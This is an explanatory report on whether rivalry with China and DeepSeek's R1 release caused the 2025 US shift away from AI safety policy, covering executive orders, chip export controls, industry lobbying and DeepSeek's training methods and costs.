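# Did competition with China and DeepSeek cause the 2025 US turn away from AI safety?

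## What changed in US AI policy in 2025, and how to test what caused it

In early 2025 the United States federal government moved from a safety framing of artificial intelligence (AI) policy to a competitiveness framing. Under the safety framing, used by officials in President Joe Biden's administration, AI policy was mainly about preventing serious harm, including catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. President Donald Trump's officials instead treated it as mainly about national lead, growth and beating rivals, above all China. People who follow AI policy disagree about what caused this change, which this report calls the 2025 turn. Some blame AI safety advocates, whose warnings of human extinction in 2023 they think went too far. Others answer that rivalry with China, which intensified in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model,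 would have pushed safety aside whatever the advocates had said.

### Before and after

Biden set the earlier policy on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), whose first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure". The order used the Defense Production Act to require companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws and dangerous behaviour in a system). Days later the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards and provide places to test models. The announcement coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley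 Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

The turn came in five steps over six months:

- 20 January 2025: on his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order through the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).
- 23 January: he signed a replacement, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It became US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and officials had 180 days to write an action plan.
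- February: Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety, a moment that Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, treats as the epitome of the shift.
- 3 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
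- 23 July: the administration published its AI Action Plan, a programme for federal agencies which, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, contains no binding obligations on developers.

Policy language, institutions and binding rules can change separately, and in 2025 they changed by very different amounts. The language changed almost completely. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but stayed inside NIST, and its staff were still expected to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities".

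There were few binding rules to remove. Congress had passed no broad AI law, and the main federal requirement for frontier developers (those building the most capable models) was to report to the government under Biden's order. This requirement applied at first to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden had not required developers to get permission before releasing a model. Trump revoked the order that created the reporting requirement, and three days later he told agencies to identify other actions they had taken under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy.

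Some researchers think the break was smaller than it looked. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents before the revocation, then added a discussion of what Trump's return had altered. They found a good deal of continuity across the first Trump administration, Biden's and the second. All three worked to shape global technical standards, restricted China's access to advanced chips, and kept up limited talks with Beijing. The chip controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. The most notable shift, in their view, was one of framing: Trump's officials avoided the word "safety". (They also counted the AI Safety Institute among the things Trump had kept, a point that Lutnick's announcement soon dated.)

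Biden's order gives the continuity view some support, since he too wanted the United States "to lead in AI". But that view fits chips and diplomacy better than domestic rules. The order's reporting duty was narrow, but it was the order's main means of making companies hand over their safety test results, so its loss was a substantive change.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is rivalry with China. On this account, officials believed that safety rules or a slower pace would let China overtake the United States (the China argument), so they removed the rules. In *Trump's AI Ambitions* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Kevin Frazier interpreted the revocation as a realignment towards speed and competitive advantage, "particularly vis-à-vis China".

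According to the overreach explanation, safety advocates are to blame because their extinction warnings of 2023, and the rules people proposed afterwards, provoked a backlash. Pérez-Urbina suggests something similar about a group of 19 technology executives and investors. Eighteen of them did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and many soon began to dismiss or play down the risks.

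Another possible cause is the change of president and of the coalition around him. Trump's supporters saw Biden's AI policy as part of a left-wing programme and wanted it scrapped along with the rest. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points to complaints about "leftist elites" by David Sacks, the entrepreneur who became Trump's "AI and crypto czar".

Industry lobbying is the remaining possible cause. Companies and investors who stood to gain from lighter rules pressed for them. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump, discussed the proposals with him at a dinner.

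The four explanations are hard to separate because one person's position can fit all of them. On a podcast with Horowitz about why they supported Trump, Andreessen objected to the idea that the United States would hamstring itself with regulation "while China lights up on this". This is an argument about competition with China, but it is also lobbying, because Andreessen was an investor who sat on the board of Meta, a large AI developer. He offered it as a reason for joining Trump's coalition. He had also criticised the part of Biden's order that singled out models by the amount of computing used, so he may also be an example of backlash.

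In their submissions on the Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all framed their requests as matters of national security, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). These submissions cannot explain why Trump revoked Biden's order, because he revoked it before he ordered the plan. They may help to explain what the plan contained, or they may show only that the companies had noticed which arguments the new administration liked.

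Pérez-Urbina attributes the change to a mixture of technological, commercial and political forces, and concedes that a study of 14 texts cannot establish what effect the texts had on policy. A mixture is probably right, but it is too easy an answer because it leaves open which forces mattered and whether the result would have been the same without one of them.

### What "independent cause" means

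Philosophers usually start from the idea that a cause makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the best-known version to David Lewis, who held in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. On this approach, asking whether safety advocates caused the turn means asking whether it would have happened without them.

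Calling rivalry with China an *independent* cause of the turn can mean that the rivalry was enough to cause it, whatever the advocates said or did. It can also mean that the advocates did not create the rivalry. This second claim is easy to establish, since no safety campaigner made China a technological power. It is harder to tell whether the rivalry was enough to cause the turn.

Another cause fully clears safety advocates of responsibility only if it was sufficient and arose independently of them. Trump's coalition may meet the first condition but may not meet the second. A Republican president might well have repealed a Democrat's order without any prompting, so the coalition could have been enough. But if investors such as Andreessen joined it partly because of rules that safety advocates had inspired, then some of its strength came from the advocates' own conduct. In *Trump pledges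 to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead blamed the White House. He argued that its unilateral order had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan work in Congress. If he is right, the overreach was Biden's, and it counts against safety advocates only to the extent that they were behind the order.

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to bring it about alone. Suppose that on the morning of a garden party, the host has flu and it is pouring with rain. Either alone would have stopped the party, so removing just one would not have saved it. Lewis's simple test therefore gives the odd result that neither the flu nor the rain made a difference, even though between them they plainly stopped the party.

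In a version with different timing, the host wakes with flu at eight and phones everyone to cancel, and the rain starts at noon. The rain would have stopped the party, but the host had already cancelled it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Similarly, showing that Chinese competition *would have* ended the safety framing sooner or later does not show that it *did*. The first claim, if true, still helps the advocates, because it means that their silence would not have saved the policy. But it needs different evidence from a claim about what happened.

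The answer can also be a matter of degree. Lewis later allowed for causes that only raise the chance of an effect, and most political causes are of that kind. The advocates' warnings might have made an already fairly likely turn more likely, or brought it on sooner.

### Three tests

The simplest check is whether the decision came before its supposed cause. Fortune reported that Trump was signalling soon after October 2023 that he would do away with Biden's order, and the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform on 8 July 2024. DeepSeek released R1 six months later, so R1 did not cause the decision to revoke the order. Some technology leaders had also shifted before R1. The texts that Pérez-Urbina scored as most enthusiastic about technology include a manifesto by Andreessen from October 2023 and essays from September 2024 by OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla,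 all published before Trump won the election.

Timing rules out R1 as the origin of the revocation, but not the wider rivalry with China, which is older than any of these decisions. R1 also came early enough that it could have influenced the Paris speech, the renaming and the Action Plan, and an event that comes too late to start a policy may still sustain or harden it. The extinction warnings came before the turn, but so did many other things, so the order of events doesn't prove that the warnings caused it.

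The next test is what reasons the decision-makers gave and whether their other actions fit those reasons. Biden's AI order was the 59th of 78 items that Trump revoked on 20 January. The reasons given at the start of the revocation document concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not China. The replacement order calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and names no rival country. The Republican platform complains that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Its passage on AI does not mention China, although a later chapter promises to revoke the country's favourable trade status.

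This counts in favour of the coalition explanation, though not decisively. "Global AI dominance" must mean dominance over somebody, and China was the obvious candidate. Politicians also choose reasons that please their supporters, and may leave out the ones that moved them. Chip policy helps test whether the reasons they gave were the real ones. An official who fears that China will overtake the United States should want to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. If an official cites China to oppose safety rules and then relaxes restrictions on chip sales, fear of China seems less likely to be the motive. That wouldn't be proof, because different officials may have made the two decisions, or the same official may believe that selling chips to China helps the United States.

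The third test is variation, meaning whether the outcome changed where the cause was absent or held where it was present. Biden's administration is the most useful comparison. It faced the same rival and repeatedly tightened the chip controls, yet it still issued the 2023 order and set up the AI Safety Institute. Rivalry with China at its 2023 strength was therefore not enough to produce the turn. But competition had grown much fiercer by 2025, so the comparison doesn't rule out the rivalry explanation.

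After Trump's victory, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept the same fundamental objectives. Britain had no Trump-like coalition in power, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that the government may have wanted to match its allies' messaging. If British ministers were following Washington, their decision is not separate evidence about why Washington changed its policy. Comparisons between governments are often hard to interpret because there are few governments to compare, they differ in many ways at once, and they watch each other.

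## The China argument and the resistance to safety rules before DeepSeek, 2017 to 2024

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from July 2017, when China's State Council (its cabinet) published a national AI plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, within a fortnight. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage.

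The plan also offered American readers some reassurance. It conceded that China still lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. It promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", and set a 2025 target for having a first set of AI laws and being able to assess the security of AI systems. On paper, at least, China's leaders meant to compete and regulate at the same time, so the plan was a poor argument for the United States to forgo regulation in order to compete.

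### Who used the China argument, and for what

Much of the evidence about how American companies used the Chinese threat comes from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that therefore has a stake in whether people blame industry or safety advocates for the 2025 turn. The article discloses the funding and names Open Philanthropy among the influences on Biden's China policy, which makes it more believable on that point.

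In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch".

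Mark Zuckerberg cited competition from China to argue for lighter regulation when he appeared before the Senate on 10 April 2018. He was there because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to iMore's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies before Senate*, Zuckerberg suggested clearer explanations of how companies use data, more control for users, and room for innovation. He said companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

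Zuckerberg used the argument fairly mildly here, since he accepted some regulation in the same answer. His private notes were blunter. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* describes press photographs of the notes, which show a prepared reply to any senator who proposed splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The article says he may have been playing on Washington's fears to stave off regulation. Facebook did not immediately answer Quartz's questions.

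Zuckerberg was defending Facebook against privacy and competition law, and nobody at the hearing was proposing rules against AI catastrophe. The exchange took place five years before the extinction warnings of 2023, so safety advocates cannot have provoked the technology industry into first using China as an argument against regulation.

Defence suppliers that wanted contracts warned about competition with China. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, presented the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reports that Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and that Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's annual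 budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The armed forces might have bought much of this without any talk of a race, so the sums are better evidence of the companies' motives than of their influence.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study how AI could strengthen national security, made the most important official statement of the case. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Its 750-page report warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commissioners wanted $40 billion for research as a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's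 *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They also called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers. These changes would have benefited several of the commissioners' employers.

Self-interest explains less of what the commission proposed on exports. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Chapter 14* recommended restricting sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, which would cost American equipment makers sales. The restrictions would be coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also build the machines. The commissioners were more cautious about AI chips themselves. They proposed controls aimed at particular uses, to stop Chinese buyers from using the chips in human rights abuses, and warned that excessive restrictions could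 damage American innovation. Biden's officials went much further the following year.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Trump's first administration had already tried to cut off individual Chinese companies. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. Suppliers avoided the restriction by arguing that goods that never passed through the United States were not American exports. In 2020 officials closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. The rule let the Commerce Department stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

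This precedent suggested a much broader policy to a group of analysts in Washington. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," Chris McGuire, who led research at the national security commission, recalled in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Trump's officials had demonstrated the legal tools for using it. Biden's staff began work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the presidential transition, and Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. That September his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

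The Commerce Department published the controls on 7 October 2022. Their main parts, as analysed in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, were meant to work together:

- **Finished chips.** Sellers needed a licence to supply the most powerful AI chips to anyone operating in China, including an American company with a data centre there. Officials would normally refuse the licence.
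- **Chip design.** Chinese companies could not easily design replacements, because the leading design software was American. If they used it for a high-end AI chip, no factory abroad could make the chip for them without risking its own supply of American equipment.
- **Chip factories.** The rules restricted sales of machines for making advanced processors and memory. For processors the line was 16 or 14 nanometres, a measure of how finely a factory can build (smaller is better). China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had only just reached 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel.
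- **Factory equipment.** China could not simply build its own machines either, since the rules also covered the American components that it would need.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an official quoted in the announcement, cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, the goal set in the 2017 plan. The announcement did not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of AI.

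### Nvidia's H800 and the 2023 revision

Developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange data. Training time therefore depends on the speed of the connections between chips as well as the speed of each chip.

According to CSIS, Biden's officials restricted only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. They hoped this would cover chips for AI data centres but not the powerful ones in devices such as game consoles. But because the rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing down just a chip's data connections.

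Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, did this. It first produced the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of its newer and more powerful H100 modified in the same way. A source in China's chip industry told Nellis and Lee (2023), in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, that the main change was to cut the transfer rate to about half. Nvidia said only that the chip complied with the rules. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it in their cloud services, where Chinese start-ups could rent computing power.

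The Commerce Department came to think that such chips gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSIS (2025). On 17 October 2023 it dropped connection speed from its test for restricted chips, according to Hsiao (2023), and added a measure called performance density. Officials told reporters that the new measure would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. The revised rules also applied to foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. Chinese developers had been able to buy the A800 and H800 legally for much of 2023.

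Officials in the administration argued over how strict the export controls should be. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and the other agencies involved rejected the proposal. Republicans in Congress thought even the stricter rules were too weak. Nvidia lobbied against the controls with little success, and a former Commerce official recalled that its representatives "wanted no line to be drawn".

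Nvidia's defeat complicates any claim that the technology industry simply invented the China threat for profit, because fear of China produced a policy that the world's leading AI chip designer strongly opposed. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, although Nvidia's sales there almost tripled because its whole business grew so quickly. Biden's officials acted on the fear even when this was expensive for an American company, but they did not conclude from it that American AI developers should have fewer rules.

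### Andreessen's answer to the extinction warnings

Marc Andreessen drew that conclusion in June 2023 in a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", four months before his better-known manifesto. He was replying to a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a week earlier. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

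In the essay, Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI could want to kill anyone, arguing that it is not alive. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China's leaders saw AI as a way to control their population and meant to spread that model abroad. He proposed letting companies build AI as aggressively as possible without government interference, and stopping the largest of them from using "incorrect claims of AI risk" to win protection from competitors (summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*).

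The essay is evidence for the overreach explanation. Andreessen said he was reacting to the extinction warnings and the attention politicians were giving them. Without the warnings, he might have written it later or not at all. But Zuckerberg had used the China argument in 2018 and defence contractors had been using it for years, so the warnings prompted Andreessen to use an argument that already existed. Besides his irritation with safety advocates, he also had a financial reason to oppose regulation. He invested in technology companies, and rules that favoured large, established developers could hurt the smaller ones that venture capitalists fund.

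Andreessen also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that bringing up China could completely change a conversation about AI with a government official, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*. Without China, the conversation was about a government that hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once China came up, the same official would say that American technology companies needed to succeed and "we need to beat the Chinese".

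Andreessen had good reason to exaggerate how persuasive he was. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who questions whether rivalry is the right way to think about AI, described something similar. She told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If they are right, the argument was already powerful among policymakers by July 2023, a year and a half before DeepSeek released R1, although it did not stop Biden from signing his AI order in October 2023.

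### The designers of the controls and the safety movement

So far, safety advocates and people worried about China look like two separate groups, but some people belonged to both.

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that two bodies outside government had the most influence on the export controls: the national security commission and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny ran. CSET scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 Matheny, the three scholars and McGuire had all joined the Biden administration, where Chhabra played a key part in designing the policy.

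Matheny had earlier researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He also worked at the national security commission. Open Philanthropy funded CSET. It also funded the RAND Corporation, a research institute that also seems to have influenced the administration, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. According to Transformer, the controls arose partly from concern about AGI and a belief that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance.

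The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that in 2021 and 2022, people interested in preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general began to concentrate on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The consultant Paul Triolo complained of a "weird obsession" with the idea that AGI would give one country a decisive edge. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety legislation, rejected his criticism in *Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI*, so at least one safety organisation publicly supported the chip controls.

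These connections are limited evidence of influence. A person's former employer doesn't show why he later supported a policy, and Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET doesn't show that it chose the center's conclusions. The timing also weakens the case. Transformer also reports that senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the month after the first controls. That concern could help to explain why they tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, but it is a less convincing explanation for the original plan, which Biden had approved by early 2022. That plan had obvious precedents in Trump's measures against Huawei, and the Commerce Department justified it on military grounds.

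By 2024 people in the AI industry were openly saying both that AI could be catastrophically powerful and that China must not get it first. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of allied countries would expand their own AI as quickly as possible while denying their rivals the necessary chips. The coalition would then offer authoritarian governments a choice. They could become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits of AI, or they could face a military strengthened by superior AI.

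Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more urgent in "Situational Awareness". He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, said that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and energy capacity. Soon after publishing the essay, he launched a fund of the same name that invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

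Chhabra's career shows how close the two worlds had become. After leaving government, he joined Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the company emphasised export controls "because we think hardware is our advantage for the next several years".

### Was the rivalry independent of safety advocates?

Much of the rivalry with China arose without them. China's State Council wrote its plan for its own reasons. Trump's first administration blacklisted Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of its most advanced chipmaking machines. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held military exercises around the island, which made Biden's officials feel they had to act quickly. If Matheny had never gone into government, the United States would probably still have adopted some chip controls, though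 perhaps narrower ones like those the national security commission proposed.

People close to the safety movement did contribute a reason to think that this race, unlike most commercial ones, could be lost for good. A country that falls behind in making cars or solar panels may later catch up, but if the first country to build AGI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the others may never be able to. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute where Matheny had worked, popularised that phrase in his writing on the dangers of superhuman AI. To anyone who accepts the idea, even a few months' delay can look extremely dangerous.

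The belief that AGI is near and will decide the balance of world power can support arguments both for and against safety rules. A supporter of the chip controls could argue that they give the United States a longer lead, and that American companies can use some of that lead to test their models properly. An opponent of safety rules can argue from the same belief that no company should waste even a month on paperwork. Safety advocates who told officials this may thus have strengthened a case against their own proposals.

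Yet opponents of regulation didn't need this idea to make the China argument. Zuckerberg's version was about ordinary commercial competition in face recognition. Andreessen thought the fear of AI killing people was absurd but still put Chinese dominance at the top of his list of risks.

The China argument therefore meets one part of the test for an independent cause fairly well, because safety advocates created neither the rivalry nor its use against regulation. They may have intensified the rivalry through the chip controls and talk of a race to AGI. No evidence from these years measures by how much, and a weaker rivalry might have had less effect on policy in 2025.

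### California's safety bill and the promises of 2024

In 2024 opponents of safety rules used the China argument against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test their powerful AI models before releasing them. Transformer calls it the first US regulatory proposal to do so. It went further than Biden's order, which required developers to report their tests but not to test a model before release. The state bill would have mattered nationally because so many leading developers have their headquarters in California.

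Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a campaign website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their state assembly members. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024.

The bill's defeat suggests that a binding safety law could fail even without Trump as president or the release of DeepSeek's R1. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the China argument. Legislators heard the warning about China and still voted for the bill, and a website's existence does not show that its slogan persuaded Newsom. Of the four explanations of the 2025 turn, only the change of president was missing from this fight, in which an investor used an argument about China to lobby against a rule that safety advocates supported.

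Six months before R1, the Republican Party had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, in a platform passage that did not mention China. Republicans had not yet said what would replace the order or what would happen to the AI Safety Institute, so DeepSeek could still influence those decisions.

Biden's policy towards China was also hardening before DeepSeek released R1. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and extended its authority over chipmaking equipment built abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Officials were already preparing a cap on AI chip sales to countries worldwide, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). They issued it as the diffusion rule in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo doubted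 how much such measures could achieve, and said in December that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

Biden competed with China without giving up on safety. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with his senior officials "came back to China". In October 2023, his administration tightened the chip controls less than two weeks before he signed the AI safety order. Raimondo's Commerce Department was responsible both for keeping advanced chips out of China and for the new AI Safety Institute.

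## January 2025: the DeepSeek release and the order of events

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, released V3, a general-purpose chatbot model, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of both, so anyone could download and run them.

Americans who followed AI already knew that China was catching up. Three days before R1 came out, Axios' *AI+* (2025) led with the news that Chinese developers were building models almost as good as the best American ones with far less money, computing power and electricity. It reported that V3 had cost about $5.6 million to train, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "a joke of a budget". The stock market did not react until ten days after the Axios report.

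### How V3 saves computing power

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional model uses all of its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, on every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Its designers split much of the network into smaller networks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

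The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model chooses experts for each token. The model represents the token as a list of numbers and has learned a list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a better match. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), V3 has 256 of these experts in a layer, and the router chooses the 8 with the highest scores. The model then combines their outputs in proportion to their scores and adds the output of a shared expert that handles every token.

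A router can easily send too many tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually discourage this with a training penalty, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

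DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and arranged the work so that chips kept computing while data travelled between them. This overlap was especially useful on the H800, because Nvidia had slowed that chip's data connections to comply with the export rules.

### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) began making R1 by training an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the base version of V3. They skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They chose problems whose answers a computer could check, such as calculations with a definite result and programs it could run against test cases. They left out mathematical proofs because these were too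 hard to check.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required format. The software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A common alternative trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers with each other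 makes that model unnecessary.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work, although nobody had taught it to. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers therefore added several thousand readable examples at the start of training and about 800,000 examples later. They also added a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

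### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's engineers calculated the cost of V3 by counting the hours that its chips had run and assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training for use as a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
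| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the main training took about 54 days.

The engineers said the total excludes their earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It counts only chip hours at an assumed rental price, so it also excludes salaries and does not measure what DeepSeek spent on buying chips.

Journalists often attached the figure to R1. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million, but noted that this excluded research and experiments. In an expanded version of their paper, Guo and colleagues put the extra cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000. Adding this to V3's training cost gives $5.87 million, so "less than $6 million" was about right for the final training of both models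 but much too low for the cost of developing them.

Comparisons with American companies exaggerated the difference further. Axios compared the $5.6 million with the hundreds of millions of dollars that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly spent to "build and train" their models, but those totals may well include the kinds of cost that DeepSeek left out. Meyer reported that some people also suspected DeepSeek had more advanced chips than it admitted. V3's training data also included web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that V3 may have picked up some of those models' knowledge this way, but said they had not included such material intentionally.

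DeepSeek had still trained a very good model with little computing power. In the same comments, Karpathy called V3 highly impressive engineering under resource constraints.

### How R1 compared with American models

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
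| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
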